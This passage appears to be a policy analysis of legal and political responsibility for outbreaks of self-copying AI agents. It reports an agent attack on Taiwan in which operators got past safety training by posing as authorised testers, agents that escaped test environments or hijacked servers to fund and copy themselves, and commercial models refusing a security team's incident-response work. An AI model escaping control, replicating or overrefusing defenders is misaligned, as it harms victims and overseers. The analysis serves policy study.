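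Computers crashed or froze at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with the problem cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to stop it.

A jury convicted Morris under the CFAA. The version then in force punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes losses of $1,000 or more. On appeal, Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the harm as well as to the access.

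The court disagreed. In the 1984 version of the law, Congress had stated the required state of mind twice, once before the access and once before the damage. In 1986 it did so only once, before the access. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Morris meant to get into the computers, but not that he meant to harm them. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Another appeals court rejected a similar argument in 1996, as Kerr notes in the *New York University Law Review*.

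The current CFAA has separate provisions for different states of mind. These are the ones that matter most for an outbreak:

| What the offender did | Required state of mind | Maximum prison term for a first offence, if nobody is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Broke in to further a fraud and gained something of value | Knowledge, and intent to defraud | 5 years |
| Sent out a program or command that caused damage | Intent to cause the damage | 10 years |
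| Broke in and caused damage | Intent to break in, and recklessness about the damage | 5 years |
| Broke in and caused damage and loss | Intent to break in | 1 year |

The two offences that require intent or recklessness about damage carry the long sentences only if the harm is serious enough. Losses of $5,000 in a year or damage to ten computers would be enough, so the example outbreak would probably qualify. Someone who programmed agents to break into servers, even as a prank, would be in much the same legal position as Morris.

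### When the agent chose the crime

Morris chose all four of the methods the worm used to get into other people's computers, including guessing their passwords, while a person who launched an agent and wrote only "keep running" chose none. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert about the July incidents, says that no court has yet addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

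Cohen and colleagues argue that the recklessness provision could apply to a company that disables a model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. By the same reasoning, it might apply to a launcher who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and prosecutors would still have to prove that the break-in was intentional. They also cite a 2021 case against Porsche over a software update that unintentionally damaged a car's systems. The court found the claim of intent adequate, but Porsche had at least chosen to send the update to its cars.

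Commentators disagreed about whether anyone could face charges over the attack on Hugging Face. Above the Law argued that the models intentionally tried to get in, which meets the law's requirement of intent. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* replied that the intent must belong to a defendant and that there was no defendant. The blog post is more convincing, because relying on the models' purpose would in effect treat them as legal persons and still not show that any human meant to break in.

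A recent civil case may make it easier to treat the launcher as the person who broke in. It concerned Perplexity's AI agent, which shops on Amazon for its users. According to the JOLT Digest (2026), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held in August that the user, not the AI company, probably "accesses" the computer when the agent acts. But those users had asked the agent to shop on Amazon, whereas the launcher of the example outbreak may never have heard of the servers that the copies hijacked.

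English law has a similar gap. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. There may be nobody to convict, because the user didn't intend a crime and the developer didn't foresee one.

If the user ordered a crime and the agent committed a larger one, Krook thinks the user would be responsible if the larger crime was of the same kind and they had foreseen it as possible. They would not be responsible for an unrelated crime that they neither intended nor foresaw. Krook's view of foresight relies on an old test. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court decided that foresight is only evidence of intent, so convicting the user might be harder than Krook suggests.

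Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 outcomes, that of a user who ordered the crime. This count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the 20 outcomes concern the agent itself, which no court could convict.

One of Krook's proposals is to adapt the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal can be liable for harm without being at fault. The launcher would count as the agent's keeper, and would be liable for the harm if they knew the agent was dangerous and lost control of it. This would suit the releases Ball describes, in which the launcher gives up control on purpose. It would rarely apply to someone who only wanted a survey of laptop prices and had no reason to think the agent was dangerous.

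### Who favours each story, and what follows

The crime story fits the US administration's existing approach. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. It specifically mentions people who use agents to take data for later use in a crime. The story also suits companies whose models or servers the agents used, because it puts the blame on a customer or a stranger.

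People who accept the crime story often also want stricter checks on customers. Ball, who doesn't assume that every launcher is a criminal, thinks nobody should be able to rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. He would also make many agents traceable to a human user and freeze the assets of agents that commit crimes. He opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents because it would push the law-abiding ones towards crime. Identity checks would make a launch like the one in the example outbreak harder, though that launcher's stolen identity might have passed them. The checks wouldn't affect copies on hijacked servers, because those copies aren't anyone's customers.

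Victims may get little compensation. The CFAA lets them sue the offender within two years, usually only if the losses came to at least $5,000 in one year, but this doesn't help if the offender can't be found. Victims also can't use the CFAA to sue over negligently designed software, so they would probably need another law to sue the model's developer. They might recover more if the launcher were one of the well-resourced people Ball has met.

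The prank story mainly helps the launcher, who could hope for a light sentence like Morris's. It also suits anyone who wants the public to stop worrying about agents, since a stunt seems to call for only a reprimand. That was a reasonable response to ChaosGPT, which could not do what its user had asked. The same prank would be much more serious with a model that could take over servers.

A prankster who regrets the outbreak may know how to stop it, but is less likely to come forward if they expect years in prison. Even Morris sent the instructions for stopping his worm anonymously. The launcher's six weeks of silence therefore don't rule out a prank.

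### How much the crime story explains

The crime story may be correct for most of the harm that AI agents have done so far. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that in the AI intrusions reported over the previous year, adversaries gave the instructions and a human stayed in the loop. The operators of the "Skynet" agent also wrote its orders themselves. In one of the server hijackings that Zenity Labs recorded, repeated commands to try again suggested that a person was steering the attack as it happened. In another, the operator's software exposed a GitHub username, the kind of mistake that gives police a good chance of finding the person responsible.

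The incidents without a criminal may also be over-represented in public debate. Most of them happened during tests or training at AI companies, which chose to publish what they found, whereas criminals don't publish reports on their operations.

Crime has been a good explanation so far partly because agents have needed people to give them servers, money and new instructions, but self-sustaining agents wouldn't need that help. Alston & Bird made its point about human control to draw a contrast with the attack on Hugging Face, in which no adversary gave instructions and no human was in the loop.

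Lemieux and Abouzeid object to calling such agents criminal, because the word assumes an intent the agents don't have, but they think criminology can still help. In routine activity theory, crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. The theory doesn't cover what offenders want, so its remedies don't depend on establishing intent. Whoever runs an agent can monitor it, the owner of a target can fix weak passwords, and the company that manages a network can restrict outside connections. In the example outbreak nobody is running the agents any more, so most of this work would fall to hosting companies and the owners of the hijacked servers.

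## The foreign attack story

People who tell the foreign attack story need evidence about a government as well as the launcher, and such evidence is hard to get. They often rely instead on some other foreign connection, such as a Chinese model or a server in Russia.

### Four claims about foreignness

An outbreak can be foreign in four ways, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What it leaves open |
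|---|---|---|
| The model was made abroad | Weights that match a published file | Who downloaded it, and where |
| The servers were abroad | Network addresses and hosting records | Who controlled them |
| The launcher was abroad | Login addresses, language, seized devices | Whom the launcher worked for |
| A state directed the launcher | Orders, payments, intercepted messages | Whether the state wanted everything the agents did |

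Suppose investigators of the example outbreak match the weights on a seized server to a Chinese company's model. The model was certainly made abroad, but a student in Ohio could have downloaded it.

The match makes a Chinese state operation slightly more likely. Suppose investigators initially put the chance of one at 10%, and think a Chinese state launcher would pick a Chinese model 90% of the time and any other launcher 70% of the time, because many good open-weight models are Chinese. With these invented numbers, the match raises the chance to (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.72, or 12.5%.

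Launchers may also choose a model because it will carry out their requests. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to break into systems, while Western AI platforms refused such work. The summary mentions no state. By contrast, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* blames a Chinese state group for an operation that ran on Claude, an American model.

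Server location is even weaker evidence of who is responsible in an outbreak than in ordinary hacking. Copies that find their own computing power will go wherever it is cheap or badly protected, so a cluster of them may form in one country without anyone having chosen it.

### When a state answers for an agent

Under Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a private person's conduct counts as a state's if the person was in fact "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state in carrying it out. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts treat many of them as a statement of existing international law.

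The International Court of Justice has read "control" strictly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States because nobody had proved that Washington had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. In 1999, an international criminal tribunal adopted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007. So a state that only gave the launcher money or a model would probably not be responsible for the outbreak under Article 8.

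This test is a poor fit for agents that keep running after their orders end. Suppose a ministry hires a contractor to copy files from a foreign agency for two weeks. The contractor's agents steal the files but keep running, and three months later 4,000 copies are funding themselves through fraud. The theft is the state's act because the ministry instructed the contractor to commit it. The frauds would also be the state's acts if the ministry had told the contractor to make the agents fund themselves by any means. But if the ministry asked only for the files and can no longer stop the agents, it neither ordered the frauds nor controls them. The Commission's commentary excludes conduct that was only incidental to an operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control".

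Oddly, a ministry that builds no off switch would have less control over its agents, and so less responsibility for what they do later. A lawyer for the victims could argue that releasing agents nobody can recall was part of the wrongful act, so the state owes compensation for the damage that followed. The lawyer would have to prove that the release caused each fraud, perhaps through dozens of generations of copies.

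If the person who launched the agents was an intelligence officer rather than a contractor, the victims wouldn't need to rely on Article 8. A state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their orders. The legal result could therefore depend on who employed the person, which investigators may never find out.

### The operation against Taiwan

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security firm Dream described a hacking operation by AI agents against an Asian government it would not name. The Financial Times identified the target as Taiwan. The next day, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that hackers using AI agents had attacked government agencies in July, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

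Dream had found an online archive of 1,395 working files from the attack. The Russian outlet The Insider retold Dream's report in detail in *ИИ-агенты самостоятельно провели 12 волн атак на госсистемы Тайваня, взломав 85 аккаунтов*. The operation ran for four days in 12 waves, with up to eight agents working at once on separate tasks. Starting from one government portal, the agents mapped 21 connected systems and found employee lists that anyone could read without a password. They got into 12 accounts by guessing passwords based on employees' ID numbers, then used the patterns they had noticed to get into 73 more. All but one of the 85 accounts also gave access to an internal information system, which did not require a second proof of identity. The agents took at least 2,564 records about people. They also probed Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

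The agents decided for themselves where to spend effort. The system initially gave each suspected weakness a 50% chance of being real, then adjusted that estimate as evidence came in. Above 95% it treated the weakness as confirmed, and below 30% it moved on. In one case a server took 21 seconds to reply, and an agent concluded that it had inserted a command into a database. Further tests showed that the delay came from a problem sending a confirmation email, and the system withdrew the finding.

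People did more of the work than the headlines suggested. Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", but CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream as saying that building such a system takes "careful adjustment to the specific task". The operators also got around the model's safety training by presenting the attack as an authorised security test. Taiwan's ministry described a mixture of manual work and help from agents, and Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Reuters that somebody had to choose the target and set the objective. People misused the agents, which chose many of the methods. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents copied themselves or paid for their own computing.

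The case for a Chinese launcher rests mainly on language. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) cites the Financial Times' report that internal messages were in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, while the stolen data was in the traditional script used in Taiwan. Dream inferred that the operator spoke Chinese. It did not attribute the attack to the Chinese government or any known group, according to HotNews.ro's *Agenți AI au atacat agenția de siguranță nucleară a Taiwanului*. The ministry said only that the hackers were overseas, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). Experts in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a CNN report published by Egypt Independent, thought the instigator was probably linked to China, "whether public or private".

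Some coverage omitted that caution. A summary at the top of TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* states that "China launched" the attack, presenting a guess about the operator's language as a finding about a government.

The language evidence has limits too. Singaporeans and many Malaysians also write simplified Chinese, and a hacker from elsewhere could use it as a disguise. The attack system wrote working files itself, so the language in them may reflect the prompt or the model more than the person behind the attack.

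Investigators had better evidence about who was behind an earlier attack. After hackers broke into a Taiwanese research centre in 2023, Cisco's researchers found malicious software used almost exclusively by China-based groups. Partly because of this, they concluded with "moderate confidence" that the hackers belonged to APT41, a group that American officials link to China's Ministry of State Security, according to Taipei Times (2024). The July attackers, by contrast, built their system on Hermes and OpenClaw, agent frameworks that anyone can download. As more hackers use the same free tools, investigators will learn less from the tools about who is using them.

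A state may still have been behind the operation. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day in 2025, and a list of officials and their departments is useful to spies, but also to fraudsters. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders can't easily check the evidence. The operator was probably Chinese-speaking, and state direction is plausible but unproven.

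### The American outages of November 2026

In the Taiwan case, the attack was real but it was unclear who directed it. In November 2026, many Americans suspected a foreign attack when there may have been no attacker.

Microsoft's services failed on 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures across the country for nearly five hours, and on 16 November JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had trouble. PJ Media's *DHS Secretary Mullin’s Theory About the Recent Outages Is Kind of Unsettling* (2026) called a coordinated cyberattack "the obvious suspicion". Vice President JD Vance said on Fox News that friends had asked him whether to build a bunker and that he had told them no.

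Officials and companies gave much more mundane explanations. The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The installation set off about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). This overloaded a communications system and disrupted radar feeds and contact with aircraft at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres. Townhall's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026) reports that JPMorgan attributed its trouble to a software bug and that Microsoft's came from a separate software fault.

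Officials did not immediately rule out an attack. Two days after the ground stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said he suspected the router or its installation but added, "we're open", and the FBI was helping with the investigation, according to Ma's *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have* (2026). On 17 November he had still not identified the root cause. *Root cause of US aviation shutdown not yet determined, Duffy says* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), a Reuters report, adds that the previous 68 installations had gone smoothly.

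Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin offered a different theory on Fox News on 16 November. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that he was "98% certain" there was no cyberattack, because nobody had claimed one and investigators saw no suspicious traffic going in or out. The lack of suspicious traffic is better evidence than the lack of a claim, which means little because spies rarely announce themselves. Mullin then said an unnamed contact in the technology industry had suggested that "SI", or superintelligence, was responsible. According to this suggestion, programs that rewrite their own code set off a ripple of changes that older systems can't keep up with.

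Mullin gave no technical evidence for this. Two days earlier, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware*). Mullin also called the outages unrelated while passing on a single explanation for all of them. Separate outages can have the same type of cause, but he didn't name an AI program involved in any of them.

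Even if the theory were right, the cause would be badly installed software, with no attacker and no agent pursuing its own survival. Fortune nevertheless ran a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets "under attack from rogue AI". Townhall found the theory "especially convincing" because the FAA had expanded SMART, an AI tool for managing air traffic, three days before the ground stop. Duffy said that SMART had played no part. Timing alone is weak evidence, because large organisations change their software all the time.

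On 30 November, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre, according to The Daily Beast's *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon’s Outage Chaos*. HPE, which owns the router maker, had said that its equipment was working as configured. Both companies have an interest in the answer, but their disagreement is about routers and leaves no obvious role for a foreign state.

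### Who gains from blaming a foreign state

A security agency can ask for more money, wider powers and more secrecy to fight a foreign enemy than to chase a fraudster. But it may not need to blame a foreign enemy to ask for a large sum. The City Weekly's *'Root cause’ of nationwide ground stop is unknown, FAA says* reports that Duffy asked Congress for $50 billion on the day of the ground stop, while he was blaming a contractor or a faulty device.

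American AI companies that compete with Chinese ones could use the story to argue for export controls on advanced chips or for limits on Chinese open models. An attack by a foreign state would strengthen that case, but the model's country of origin alone would not.

Victims may prefer the foreign attack story because being beaten by a foreign power is less embarrassing than being breached through their own carelessness. In Taiwan, one application had three leftover test entrances that let anyone in without a password. An agency with such weak defences would look better if public attention stayed on an unstoppable foreign AI. Taiwan's ministry did not make that excuse, at least in public, and said that the affected agencies had dealt with the attack.

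The story can also cost victims money, because many insurance policies exclude acts of war. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, which several Western governments blamed on Russia, insurers cited that exclusion in refusing to pay the drug company Merck. Merck won in a New Jersey appeals court in 2023, but by then Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to explicitly exclude some state-backed cyberattacks. An owner of hijacked servers in the example outbreak might therefore have a better chance of an insurance payout if the launcher turned out to be a thief rather than a foreign state.

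### What follows, and what a mistake would cost

A government that accepts the story will probably consider sanctions first. Sanctions can freeze the property of a named official or company, but they would do little to copies that fund themselves through small frauds under stolen names. The government may also classify its evidence to protect its spies and informants. Outside laboratories might then be unable to get the captured prompts and memory files they need to rerun the agents.

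Retaliation could harm bystanders without stopping the agents. Suppose a government knocks out 600 of the 4,000 copies by attacking servers in the accused country. If the number of copies still grows by 20 a day, as in the earlier example, it will be back to 4,000 in 30 days. Some of the attacked servers would belong to hospitals or small firms whose machines the agents had hijacked.

If the accusation is wrong, the government has harmed a state that did nothing and given whoever launched the agents time to destroy records. The Commission's commentary warns that a state that takes countermeasures based on its own assessment may be held responsible for them if that assessment is wrong.

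A false accusation can also leave the real fault in place. If the FAA had treated the ground stop purely as a foreign attack, its engineers might have spent days looking for intruders while they kept installing the routers. Instead, the FAA paused the installations and switched off the new routers while the FBI kept looking for signs of an attack. Investigators of an outbreak could likewise remove copies and secure servers before they know whether any government was involved.

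## The charge that open weights were reckless, and the replies

The launcher of the example outbreak may be a thief, a prankster or a foreign agent, but in each case they used a model that its developer had put online for anyone to download. Critics of open weights argue that the developer therefore shares the blame. Their argument has five premises:

1. The outbreak ran on weights that the developer published.
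2. Nobody can undo the publication.
3. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
4. No provider can cut the agents off.
5. The developer could foresee all this.

Even if all five claims are true, they don't establish recklessness. A company that makes kitchen knives can foresee that some buyers will stab people, and it can't take the knives back, but few would call it reckless. The critics also need to show that the release made an outbreak noticeably more likely, and that its benefits didn't justify the extra risk. Most of the disagreement is about those two points.

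### What the developer would have to have known

Many US states have borrowed from the definition of recklessness in the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the Code, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and if doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in their situation. A negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed. Critics of open weights usually make a moral charge rather than a criminal one, but the definition is a good guide to the evidence they need.

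The charge of recklessness would require the developer to have known, before the release, that the model had a real chance of keeping itself running if someone misused it, though not who would launch the agents or when. If the developer had watched the model copy itself across a test network and published it the following week, that would be strong evidence for the charge. A general awareness that criminals use AI would be much weaker evidence.

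A developer that never ran such a test would probably be negligent rather than reckless, unless it skipped the test because it suspected what the result would be. The volunteers in Carro and Lagnado's study blamed both kinds of developer about equally.

The Chinese company Z.ai publicly acknowledged the risks of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned on 14 August that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model. Z.ai also said it could not control how people used or modified the weights after their release.

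On GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page, Z.ai writes that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The model solved 130 of 869 hacking tasks, with up to six hours for each, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, solved 39. Z.ai must have expected some improvement, because it had trained the model to find vulnerabilities.

So Z.ai knew that GLM-5.3 could help hackers. It is less clear whether Z.ai knew the model could help start an outbreak, because none of the benchmarks on that page measures whether the model can copy itself or pay its own running costs. The delay supports both sides, since it shows that Z.ai was aware of a risk but did not simply ignore it. How much credit Z.ai deserves depends on what it changed in those two weeks.

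Whether the release was reckless also depends on its date. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Anthropic reported in October that the model could spread through a simplified test network. Z.ai could have run a similar test in June, but it didn't have Anthropic's results, which now serve as a warning to anyone publishing an equally capable model.

### Losing control of the weights

Hardly anyone disputes that releasing a model's weights can't be undone. GLM-5.3's page recorded more than 410,000 downloads in one month, and other people had already made 37 compressed versions of the model. If Z.ai deleted the page, those copies would still work.

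There is also little doubt that people can get round GLM-5.2's safeguards. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed the model in July and found that it might resist jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI noted that people can bypass the safeguards of any open-weight model they run themselves. A launcher might not need to, because GLM-5.2's safeguards already allowed it to help agents develop software for break-ins.

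Advocates of open weights can reply that safeguards on closed models fail too. Anthropic blames a Chinese state group for a spying operation that used Claude, a closed model. But a company that discovers a weakness in its closed model can fix it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open model can only fix the next version.

The fourth premise, that no provider can cut the agents off, is true of copies that run the weights themselves. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus built by researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. It uses open-weight models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers' graphics processors to work out how to infect more. A virus like this never sends a request to an AI company, so no company can stop it by closing an account.

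A closed provider has such a switch but may be slow to use it. OpenAI took days to notice the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even though they were running on its own systems. Hosting companies can also shut down rented servers, whether the model running on them is open or closed.

### The incidents came from closed laboratories

Advocates can also point out that the best-documented incidents of 2026 involved closed models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic later found a fourth incident of its own, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed.

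This reply is weaker than it looks. Anthropic could find that incident because it had the transcripts, while the developer of an open model has no record of what strangers do with it, so incidents involving open weights are less likely to be discovered. Open models can also get out of their test environments. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so during a cybersecurity test. It didn't try to hack anything once it was out, but it may not have needed to, because the answers to the test were freely available online.

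OpenAI could also end its incident by stopping its own runs, which tends to support the critics' fourth premise. The incidents show that closed models can be dangerous, but not that open ones are safe.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a more useful test, which was to measure the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. Their framework has six steps: identify the threat, estimate the existing risk, consider the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily people could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They applied it to earlier research on misuse and found that most studies had not covered all six.

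The existing risk of an outbreak is above zero. Criminals have run botnets, networks of hijacked devices, for decades. One of them, Kimwolf, contained more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Closed models also offered comparable hacking ability before open ones did. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI, the British institute, reached the same conclusion from its narrower hacking tasks.

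GLM-5.2 therefore gave attackers little technical ability that paying customers lacked, but it let them work unsupervised. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains that hackers used to buy jailbreak prompts and stolen API keys (passwords that let software use a company's model), and can now download GLM-5.2 instead. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects that private use without guardrails will let criminals manage teams of hacking agents from the first break-in onwards. But an expert quoted by Axios said much of the AI-written malware seen so far was not very good, and most attackers still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

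A calculation with invented numbers shows why the launcher's other options matter so much. Suppose the chance of an outbreak within a year is 5% if the developer publishes its model and 4% if it doesn't, because the launcher could probably find another one. The marginal risk is

5% − 4% = 1 percentage point.

If an outbreak then happens on the published weights, there is only about a one-in-five chance that there would have been no outbreak without the release. If no other suitable model existed and the chance of an outbreak without the release was 1%, the marginal risk would be four percentage points, and the release would probably be decisive.

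However, this test can excuse every developer. Suppose six developers publish equally capable models. Each can truthfully say that withholding its own would have changed very little, although the risk would have been far lower if all six had held back. Marginal risk should therefore be measured for both the single release and the general practice of releasing such models. A low figure for the single release is a good defence for one developer, but it does not show that the practice is safe.

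The first developer to reach a new level of ability has a weaker excuse. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, so Z.ai could not have said that people could already download an equally good one. It could have said that they would soon be able to, and Kimi K3 appeared about a month later.

A related reply is that the dangerous abilities have already spread. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies to mean that the agencies no longer think it is possible to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. That may be right about today's tools, but in April AISI measured some of its largest jumps ever in two closed models. Withholding the weights of a similarly capable open model would at least give defenders a few more months.

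### Do defenders need open models?

The advocates' best evidence comes from Hugging Face, whose staff turned to GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused to help them analyse the July attack. Hugging Face says the work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and that the providers' guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen passwords inside the company.

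The report of the refusals seems to be true, though people sometimes exaggerate it. In a later report quoted by Fortune (2026), Hugging Face identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and wrote that they "refused a large part of that work", so they did not refuse all of it. The account also comes from a company whose business is hosting open models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders to prepare for the same problem, but it relies on Hugging Face's account without independently confirming it.

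Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers could solve part of the problem by giving verified responders a less restricted version of these models. Companies would still find it harder to keep sensitive data in-house without weights they can run themselves, but a developer could license the weights to vetted organisations instead of publishing them. Small firms and volunteers would probably be the last to get a licence.

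Z.ai also justified releasing GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, but it could have found those without publishing any weights. The better argument for publication is that other defenders can use the weights to search for flaws in systems that Z.ai will never see.

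### What the parties argued in 2026

The public argument intensified in July, when Kimi K3 nearly matched the leading American models and some US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. Presidential adviser David Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that critics saw this as regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out.

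On 24 July, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) adds that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort and that OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he doubted their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while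 a vaccine campaign takes years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the opposite case on 10 August. Reuters reports that he called for lower US barriers to open models as Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that runs on a personal computer with one graphics card. According to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, he argued in a 14-page essay that distributing AI widely protects people against concentrated power. If he is right, this is a large benefit to weigh against the risk of an outbreak, but it does not address the worry that nobody could stop the copies. Models that run on cheap hardware are also the ones a self-sustaining agent could most easily afford to run.

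Some readers saw Anthropic's October replication tests as another move in this dispute. Freedom Bunker (2026) carried an article accusing Anthropic of "casting a Chinese open model as proto-malware" to build a case for limits on its competitors. The article notes that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the full sequence, and that Anthropic had accused Z.ai of distillation, or training a model on another model's output. It also names the French developer Mistral and Hugging Face among the signatories of the July letter.

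Anthropic's tests only partly fit that reading. The researchers also used Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, both American. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could complete the sequence too. Even the hostile article says that Anthropic recommended defences such as monitoring internet traffic and getting rid of default passwords, with no new rules for AI laboratories. Its claim that Anthropic was "begging" for a ban contradicts Amodei's post.

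The suspicion still has some basis, because mandatory testing would cost money and a small open-weight developer could find it harder to pay than Anthropic would. Amodei replies that recent proposals would exempt less capable models. But neither Anthropic's interest in limits nor Nvidia's interest in selling chips to people who run open models shows whether a particular release was reckless.

### Whether the launcher's guilt clears the developer

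Many advocates of open weights hold the user responsible, arguing that the developer published a general tool and somebody else chose to let it run on its own. American courts often accept a similar argument, treating a stranger's deliberate crime as breaking the link between an earlier careless act and the harm. They make an exception when the earlier act was careless because it risked such a crime. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's keys in the door can't escape blame by pointing out that a burglar used them.

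This reply therefore depends partly on what the developer knew. It is strongest if the launcher ordered the frauds and the developer had no reason to expect an outbreak. If the launcher wrote only "keep running" and the developer had seen the model break into servers during tests, the reply is weaker, and finding the launcher guilty would not clear the developer.

### The same outbreak on a closed model

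In a second version of the example outbreak, the 4,000 copies behave the same way but send their requests to a closed model through stolen API keys.

| Argument | Open weights | Stolen access to a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can't take the model back | True | False: it can change or withdraw the model |
| The launcher can defeat the safeguards | True, by removing them | Sometimes true, by tricking the model until the developer fixes the weakness |
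| No provider can cut the agents off | True of copies that run the weights themselves | False, though the agents may steal new keys |
| The developer could foresee the misuse | Depends on its tests and the date | Depends on the same things, and on how well it guards against stolen keys |
| The launcher could have used another model | Depends on what else was available | Probably true: they could have downloaded an open one |
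| Defenders need models they can run themselves | Still applies | Still applies |
| The launcher is responsible | Still applies | Still applies |

The critics' two most distinctive premises fail in the second version, because the developer can withdraw the model and revoke the keys. The critics could still accuse the developer of releasing a dangerous product or monitoring its customers too loosely. The closed developer could also use the advocates' defence and say its model made little difference, since the launcher could have downloaded a similar one.

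Canceling stolen keys might not end the outbreak quickly. Suppose the agents share 200 stolen keys. If the developer cancels 20 a day and the agents steal 10, the last key is gone after 20 days. If the agents steal 25 a day, their supply grows by five a day. The developer could still cut them off by blocking their pattern of requests or suspending the model for everyone, neither of which is possible with downloaded weights.

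### What each side would do next

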